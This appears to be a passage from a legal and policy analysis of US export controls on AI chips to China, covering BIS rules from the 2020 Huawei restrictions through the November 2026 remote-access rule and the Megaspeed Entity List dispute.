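Huawei could still get around its listing by having its chips made abroad. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Imposes Additional Trade Restrictions on Huawei* explains that Huawei's design unit, HiSilicon, relied on outside manufacturers that used American technology and software. A finished chip from Taiwan might contain almost no controlled US parts, so the 25% rule on American content did not make it subject to the EAR.

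BIS responded by extending the foreign direct product rule. An older version already covered some foreign goods made with sensitive US technology, depending on the type of product and its destination. On May 15, 2020, BIS added a version that depended on the buyer, which it published in the Federal Register (2020). Suppose that Huawei designs a chip and a foundry in Taiwan, a factory that makes chips for other companies, produces it. The foundry has to ask:

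1. Does the factory contain equipment that is essential to making this chip? Testing equipment counts.
2. Is that equipment a direct product of US technology or software under certain ECCNs? The equipment itself can come from another country.
3. Did Huawei or one of its listed affiliates produce the design?
4. Does the foundry know that the chip is going to Huawei or one of those affiliates?

If every answer is yes, the chip is subject to the EAR and the foundry needs a license, even if the chip never enters the United States. A foundry could rarely answer no to the questions about equipment, because advanced chip factories depend on machines from American companies such as Applied Materials. BIS allowed chips already in production on May 15 to ship until mid-September.

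The design condition left a gap, since Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. BIS removed the condition in August 2020, so off-the-shelf chips for Huawei could also need a license, as Covington's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology Abroad* (2020) explains. On the day of the change, the Commerce Department (2020) announced that it was adding another 38 Huawei affiliates to the Entity List.

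This is an ambitious claim of jurisdiction, because it lets BIS control what a foreign factory sells today based on a machine the factory may have bought years ago. When a public commenter later questioned the legality of the newer foreign direct product rules, BIS replied in a single sentence that it had determined they were "consistent with ECRA". After the Changji decision, a foreign chipmaker would have struggled to persuade a court otherwise.

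### The rule of October 7, 2022

BIS's October 7, 2022 rule applied to China as a whole instead of a list of buyers. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) connects the rule with a speech three weeks earlier by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. Sullivan argued that staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. The earlier practice of raising the limit on computing speed every few years had suited the aim of staying a couple of generations ahead.

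BIS gave its reasons for the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030 and, according to BIS, was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous systems, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. BIS added that military-civil fusion made it hard to tell which products would end up in restricted programs. This last point is important because the other reasons would mostly justify controls on military and police buyers.

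For chips, BIS created ECCN 3A090. A chip fell under it only if it met two thresholds:

- **Compute:** trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
- **Interconnect:** the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

The interconnect threshold existed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A companion entry, 4A090, covered computers containing such chips. Exports of either to China needed a license, and applications faced a presumption of denial.

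Weaker chips could need a license too if the seller knew they were going into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined that as a system with at least 100 petaflops (100 thousand trillion operations per second) of 64-bit computing, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. It also wrote foreign direct product rules for advanced computing chips and for supercomputer parts, and a stricter one for 28 organizations already on the Entity List. The 28 included SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek, which BIS had listed in 2019 over surveillance and which now faced tighter limits on foreign-made chips.

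The rule also aimed to stop China from making equivalent chips itself. A new entry, 3B090, covered certain machines that deposit very thin layers of metals such as cobalt and tungsten. BIS then went much further with an end-use control. A seller needed a license for *any* item subject to the EAR if it knew that a Chinese factory would use the item to develop or produce chips, and the factory made any of these:

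- logic chips at the 16/14-nanometer level or more advanced, or with non-planar transistors
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometers or less
- NAND flash storage with 128 layers or more

Americans needed a license to help such factories even with equipment the EAR didn't cover. For example, an American engineer could need one to service a Japanese machine at an advanced chip factory in China. BIS based this requirement on its power over support for weapons of mass destruction. It informed the public that work on advanced chips in China "could involve" such support, so the engineer could need a license even without knowing of any weapons program. The requirement mostly affected people who worked in commercial chip factories.

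BIS decided not to use ECRA's emerging-technology process for the new tool controls because that process would have required notice and a comment period. The tool controls took effect on the day of release, the limits on Americans five days later, and the chip controls on October 21. BIS expected the package to produce only about 1,700 extra license applications a year.

Companies complained that the controls were too complex and took effect too quickly. BIS answered a year later that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and supercomputer parts.

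### Working through the formula

In October 2023 BIS gave its compute measure a name, total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation**

BIS writes this as twice the number of multiply-accumulate operations, times the bit length. The number is doubled because each operation combines a multiplication and an addition, which chipmakers' published speeds normally count separately already. If a chip supports several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest result, and it excludes inflated speeds that depend on skipping zeros in the data.

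Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% above the threshold. It exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The table compares the A100 with three other Nvidia chips. Density, which BIS began to use in 2023, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

| Chip | Calculation | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Density | Meets 2022 thresholds? | Meets 2023 thresholds? |
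| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with the A800, which had the same computing power as the A100 but slower connections. It met only one of the rule's two thresholds, so Nvidia could sell it in China. Nvidia also made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

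BIS removed the interconnect threshold in October 2023, according to the National Law Review. That alone was enough to cover the A800 and H800. The density measure addressed a different workaround, which was to sell customers more chips of a smaller size. Half an A100 would have a TPP of 2,496, well under 4,800, but its density would still be about 6.0.

Under the revised 3A090, a data-center chip fell into the most restricted group if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second group covered chips below those thresholds that had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could ship some chips in this second group to China after notifying BIS.

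Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is too low to meet the other threshold. It has 15% of the H100's theoretical computing power, but its memory is larger and faster than a standard H100's, and TPP doesn't measure memory. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic when a finished model is generating text, so the H20 was considerably more useful than its TPP suggests. BIS had run into much the same problem with MTOPS, because when sales depend on a single number, whatever it doesn't measure becomes important.

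The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the chip controls to many more countries, mainly to stop China from obtaining chips through them. Applications for destinations outside Macau and the arms-embargo group got a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country in that group. One commenter warned that Chinese developers could avoid the supercomputer controls by renting computing power abroad. BIS said it shared the concern and was considering how to respond, and its rule on remote access came three years later.

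### Memory, foundries and the rest of the world

In December 2024 BIS extended 3A090 to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. The control applied to stacks that could transfer more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of area, a threshold that all HBM then in production exceeded. A foreign direct product rule covered stacks made abroad, which mattered because South Korean companies make most of them. The control did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so it did not stop sales of the H20.

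BIS published two more rules in the last week of the Biden administration. The first, the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared on January 15, 2025 and would have required a license for advanced computing chips almost everywhere in the world. It sorted countries into three tiers:

- **The United States and 18 close partners**, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive chips with few restrictions.
- **Most other countries** had a default limit of 790 million TPP each through 2027, roughly 50,000 H100s. Approved data-center operators could get more, and small orders did not count toward the limit.
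- **Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau**, faced a presumption of denial.

BIS was now using TPP, originally a way to describe a single chip, to set quotas for entire countries. The rule also created ECCN 4E091 for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, so BIS would have controlled AI models as well as hardware. In May 2025, before most of the requirements applied, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

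The second rule, on due diligence by foundries, followed on January 16. A few months earlier, a chip made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had turned up in a Huawei AI processor, apparently after another Chinese company ordered it. The 2020 rule had depended on what a foundry knew about its customer, but the new one required the foundry to find out. Foundries and packaging companies had to presume that any logic chip at the 16/14-nanometer level or more advanced was a restricted data-center chip. They could overcome the presumption if the designer was on an approved list or had applied to join it, or if a trusted packager confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (the A100 has 54 billion).

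### Have the chip controls worked?

If the aim of the controls was to limit China's computing power, there is strong evidence from 2026 that they worked. A November report in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* series estimated that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

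That compares only two sites, but estimates of chip production support the same conclusion. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's supply of usable HBM at 73 times Huawei's in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. It expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplying the two ratios puts the total computing power of Huawei's output at about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates 4% for 2026, but it deliberately makes very generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei could produce.

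China's chip industry was behind before 2022, so the controls don't explain the whole gap. But Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and stuck with older manufacturing processes, and BIS restricts both the memory and the tools needed to improve those processes, so I think the gap is hard to explain by ordinary commercial lag alone.

Objections to the controls mostly concern their effects on American and Chinese industry. American companies lose sales that would help pay for their next products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. Companies had also warned BIS that foreign manufacturers would avoid American technology to escape the foreign direct product rules. BIS declined to narrow the rules but said it would watch for this.

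The controls also give Chinese customers more reason to buy from Huawei. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* found that Chinese chips were catching up in their specifications, but that their software was unstable and poorly documented. It predicted that developers would keep choosing Western chips for training when they could get them. Without access to those chips, developers have a reason to put up with Huawei's software and help improve it.

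There are signs that this is happening. Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and power some training, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. But China was building its own chip production well before the AI boom, and would probably have continued without the controls. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that China was pursuing a "full-stack approach", from chips to applications.

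So far, the extra push toward Chinese chips looks small next to the computing power that the controls have kept out. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s, which are more powerful successors to the H100, would give China more AI computing power in 2026 than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The longer-term balance is much less certain. Huawei plans to catch up mainly by stacking circuits vertically, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei's first AI chip of that kind until 2030.

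## The Bureau's powers under dispute, 2025 to December 2026

By 2025 BIS had little trouble defending its authority over chips made in Taiwan. The newer disputes are about how it uses that authority: whether it can drop a rule just by announcing the change, whether the government can take a share of the revenue from sales it licenses, and whether controls on goods can also cover services.

### A rule that BIS dropped but did not repeal

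On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would write a replacement. The announcement did not amend the Code of Federal Regulations, so a worldwide license requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce stayed in the EAR for eighteen months, until BIS published a formal repeal in November 2026.

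Under the October 2023 rules, an exporter needed a license to sell advanced computing chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. The AI Diffusion Rule absorbed that requirement into a much broader worldwide one, so a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia then needed a license mainly because almost every foreign buyer did. Once BIS stopped enforcing the broader requirement, exporters could reasonably ask which provision still covered the Malaysian data center. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a "lack of clarity" throughout the period.

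On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters needed a license to sell chips such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation to any company whose ultimate parent was in China, wherever the company itself was. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have bought such chips without licenses before then, but that Trump administration officials disputed whether a gap had ever existed. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS maintained that dropping the rule had left the earlier regulations in place.

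BIS's account of what it intended is probably the better one, since nobody in government had proposed freeing Chinese subsidiaries from the controls. But it would have had a harder time penalizing an exporter who read the published text and the May 2025 announcement together and reached the wrong conclusion. BIS could easily have avoided the problem with a formal repeal. ECRA exempts it from notice and comment, so a repeal required little more than publishing a notice in the Federal Register and informing two congressional committees.

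### Paying for a license

BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter. It used this power in April 2025 against Nvidia's H20, which fell below the published thresholds. The letter covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth, on the grounds that buyers might use them in a Chinese supercomputer.

The government reversed itself in July. Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of licenses, and Lutnick indicated that the decision was part of a broader deal on rare earths, according to The Hill. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) protested to Lutnick that the administration was using the controls as a "bargaining chip", and quoted ECRA's language on denying other countries a military advantage. But ECRA also allows controls that further US foreign policy, and a deal to secure minerals that American manufacturers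 need arguably furthers it.

The money was harder to defend. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales of certain chips in China. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 there, with the government taking 25%. Two legal provisions stand in the way of such deals:

- **ECRA** bars any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application.
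- **The Constitution** provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State."

Trump argued that the country should get something in return for letting the companies sell. When reporters asked about the law, the White House said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics.

The government has three plausible defenses. It could call the payments voluntary, but a company that needs a license from the party asking for money doesn't have much choice. It could argue that it was charging for the sale and not for the application, although "in connection with" is broad language. Its strongest defense is that a chip shipped straight from Taiwan to China never leaves an American state, so the constitutional ban may not apply, but the government would still have to overcome the ban in ECRA.

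The Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998) would also weaken the government's case wherever the Constitution does apply. The Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because the government based it on the value of the cargo, which did not reliably reflect the exporter's use of the harbor. A percentage of Nvidia's revenue has even less to do with the cost of reviewing its application.

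In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, exempting chips that stay for uses such as American data centers. BIS also required laboratory testing in the United States before the chips could go to China. A Taiwanese-made H200 bound for China therefore enters the United States, incurs the tariff and leaves again. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, so the tariff is much easier to defend legally than a share of revenue, though it has nearly the same effect as an export tax. A court may never decide whether this arrangement is legal, because the companies with the clearest right to sue also want the licenses.

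Under BIS's January rule, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The table applies those limits to the manufacturers' published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible for case-by-case review? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
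| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

AMD's chip passes the TPP test by less than 1%, which suggests that BIS chose the products first and then set the limit to fit them. The second limit fixes a weakness of the earlier rules, which ignored the memory speed that made the H20 so useful. Exporters must also certify that the United States has enough supply and that Chinese orders won't delay American ones or take up foundry capacity, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

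BIS said the change would help preserve American leadership in AI. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), senators objected that Trump had approved the H200 hours after the Justice Department announced a crackdown on a network smuggling the same chips into China. In March 2026 Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren asked Lutnick to pause all active licenses for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China and Southeast Asia. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026) reports that the two senators cited an indictment involving the server maker Super Micro and argued that BIS could no longer rely on assurances from executives with a financial stake.

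A law enacted in August 2025 requires Commerce to report to Congress every year on license applications for sales to parties on the Entity List, or on a similar list of military end users, in countries under a US arms embargo. The reports must include who applied, what they wanted to sell, to whom, and what BIS decided. They are useful for checking how strictly BIS treats Huawei, for example, but they leave out most of the H200 dispute because the law doesn't cover sales to Chinese internet companies that aren't on either list.

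### When half a company counts

BIS used to apply Entity List restrictions only to the organizations named on the list. A listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name, and BIS then had to find and list that too, as it did repeatedly with Huawei's affiliates.

The Affiliates Rule, published on September 30, 2025, extended the restrictions automatically to any foreign company that listed parties own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. The Treasury already used the same test for financial sanctions. Suppose that Alpha and Beta are on the Entity List:

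- Alpha owns 30% of a chip designer and Beta owns 20%. Together they own 50%, so the designer is restricted.
- Beta sells 1% to an unlisted investor. The total falls to 49% and the designer is no longer restricted, though an exporter should treat the remaining stakes as a warning sign.
- Alpha owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of a factory. Alpha's economic share of the factory is only 25%, but the factory is restricted. The holding company counts as restricted itself, so all of its 50% stake counts.
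- Alpha owns 49% of the holding company instead. Now neither the holding company nor the factory is restricted.

The rule made it harder to evade a listing by using a new company name. It also shifted much of the investigative work from BIS to exporters, who would have to trace shareholders through countries that don't publish ownership records.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China also suspended new controls on rare earths. On November 9, 2026, BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, without giving a reason in its notice.

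ECRA doesn't prevent BIS from suspending a control for a trade deal. But BIS had put the rule into force without first taking comments, citing the risk that listed companies were buying through subsidiaries. That risk remained when BIS suspended the rule in November 2025. If BIS could wait more than a year to address it, it probably had time to hear from exporters before the rule took effect.

### Renting a chip

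A Chinese company can train a model on an H100 that it rents in Malaysia over the internet, and until November 2026 the EAR generally did not prohibit this. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer sends data to a machine and receives the results, but the machine stays where it is and nobody transfers its technology. BIS took a similar view of software on American servers, as long as foreign users couldn't download it or obtain its code.

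In June 2026, Lutnick wrote to the AI company Anthropic and told it to suspend exports of its Mythos and Fable models to every country and to all foreign nationals, according to Reuters (2026). He cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy them. ECRA authorizes controls on support for foreign military intelligence, but most of Anthropic's customers use its models on remote servers and never receive a copy. On BIS's older reading, that use would not normally be an export, which makes the order rather puzzling. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models to the public.

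The House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control under ECRA. A company challenging BIS could cite the vote as evidence that existing law didn't cover rentals, although Congress also passes laws to confirm powers that an agency arguably has.

BIS's rule of November 19, 2026 avoids the problem by controlling the chip instead of the rental. As in the Frankfurt example, a seller needs a license if it knows that the data center will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies from China, Macau or the other arms-embargoed countries, or to their subsidiaries. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

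Chips already abroad are the harder case, since nobody is shipping them. Under the EAR, an in-country transfer includes a change in how someone uses an item, even if the item stays in the same building. If a Malaysian data center stops serving local banks and starts renting its chips to a Chinese AI developer, BIS can treat that as a transfer and require the data center to get a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the operator had no part in the original export.

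"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 758 H100s:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3**

The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model had about 32.4 million TPP in total, or 2.7 times the limit. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between buildings, because BIS adds together the TPP of data centers that share work over a network. The operator also can't use the usual 25% allowance for American content by putting the chips into a foreign-made server.

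BIS says commercial recommender systems, including those of social media companies, are exempt because they don't pose the same security threat. The exemption could be difficult to enforce, since a retailer can use the same chips to recommend products and to train a language model.

The separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data center's customers are. American-owned companies can be exempt from this requirement, but not from the remote access control. This distinction matters for deals such as Oracle's $7 billion plan to lease chips to the Chinese company Tencent. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the plan based on press reports.

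Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns that they otherwise "face future export restrictions". This threat is milder than a penalty for breaking the law, perhaps because BIS's position is weak on chips that companies exported under the old interpretation. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of those earlier arrangements "contestable".

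Export controls still don't obviously cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in Virginia, because nobody has exported the hardware. The House bill would deal with that case more directly.

### Who decides

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the remote access rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. It is unusual for BIS to say that another department wrote one of its regulations. White House direction of a rule is not unusual, because ECRA has the commerce secretary carry out the controls on the president's behalf.

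The announcement came on November 15, during a public argument over Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List "for months", but that "Commerce has the pen".

Bessent's remark doesn't fit easily with the formal procedure, in which Commerce has one vote on the committee that chooses names for the list. The Trade Representative has no vote, and the Treasury takes part only in some cases. If the Treasury took part in this one, the three departments Bessent named would have had three of the five votes, a majority. If not, they had two of four, which isn't enough. It is also possible that the committee never voted, and that Commerce, which chairs it and publishes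 the listings, didn't move the case forward. Bessent told CNBC to ask Commerce about its "internal processes".

*White House weighs Commerce Secretary Lutnick's ouster amid Nvidia export concerns* (2026) cites a June Reuters report that the administration had held off listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies flagged as security risks. Former Commerce officials told CBS News that the department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling.

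Commerce and the Justice Department replied with a joint statement to correct what they called inaccurate information (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) sets out their timeline. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

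According to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), the *New York Times* had instead reported that Commerce halted its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators and said that senior Commerce officials had approved the contact. Commerce officials denied that its leaders had told investigators to share information with Nvidia or had interfered in the case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that Commerce paused the inquiry at the Justice Department's request. The published timeline gives no date for the handover, so it doesn't show whether Nvidia's contact played a part.

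A criminal investigation also doesn't fully explain the wait. BIS can list a company based on significant risk, without proving a violation or waiting for charges. Prosecutors sometimes want to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least the June 2025 inspection.

BIS filed the listing on November 23, 2026, ten days after Bessent's interview. It covers Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, on the list's usual terms. BIS cited the "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not say that any of them had done so. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) notes that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law. One of the other six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese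 company Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal avenue to defend itself, though few are promising after the Changji decision.

White House officials discussed removing Lutnick in mid-November, according to Reuters. Trump said on November 16 that he had no plans to fire him and that Lutnick had "done a very good job", as Political Wire's *Trump Says He Has No Plans to Fire Lutnick* (2026) relays. Lutnick was still in office on December 3, when the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he would testify voluntarily before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17.
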